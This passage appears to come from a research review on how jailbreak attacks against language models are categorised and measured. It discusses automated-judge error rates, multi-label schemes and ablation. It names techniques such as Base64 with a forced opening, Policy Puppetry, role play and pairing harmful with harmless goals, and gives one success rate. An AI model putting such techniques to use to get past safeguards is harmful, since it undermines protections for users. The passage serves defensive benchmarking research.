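The automated judge was also inaccurate, missing 16.4% of the answers that humans labelled unsafe and flagging 37.9% of those they labelled safe. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, even if all of them were safe, but the published rate for every category is lower. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled sample. Nobody knows how much lower, or whether it differed between encoding and role play.

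Peláez-González and colleagues keep one label per attack but add a category for mixed attacks. This leaves nothing out, but the mixed category contains attacks with little in common. It would include both Base64 with a forced opening and Policy Puppetry, and a developer could learn very little from their average success rate.

Several labels describe a real attack prompt better than one does. Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of text instead of whole prompts, and each label must come with the words that support it. In the existing collections, only 38.3% of templates belonged to a single class. Obfuscation appeared alone in only 4 of 252 templates, though this is partly because the scheme counts nearly every command as a class of its own.

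The labels were also fairly consistent. A language model labelled the templates, and one of the researchers independently labelled 300 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the researcher scored 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. The researcher helped invent the scheme, so outsiders might agree with the model less often. Still, the result suggests that detailed rules and quoted evidence can make several labels nearly as repeatable as MLCommons wants a single label to be.

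One label per attack therefore works for a benchmark of deliberately simple attacks, and several labels are better for recording the attacks people actually use. But with several labels, each category's success rate includes the effects of whatever else was in the prompt. In the student challenge, attacks that used a forced opening and paired the harmful goal with a harmless one succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, and the labels can't show how much either part contributed. Researchers can find that out only by removing one part at a time, as Yuan and colleagues did with CipherChat.
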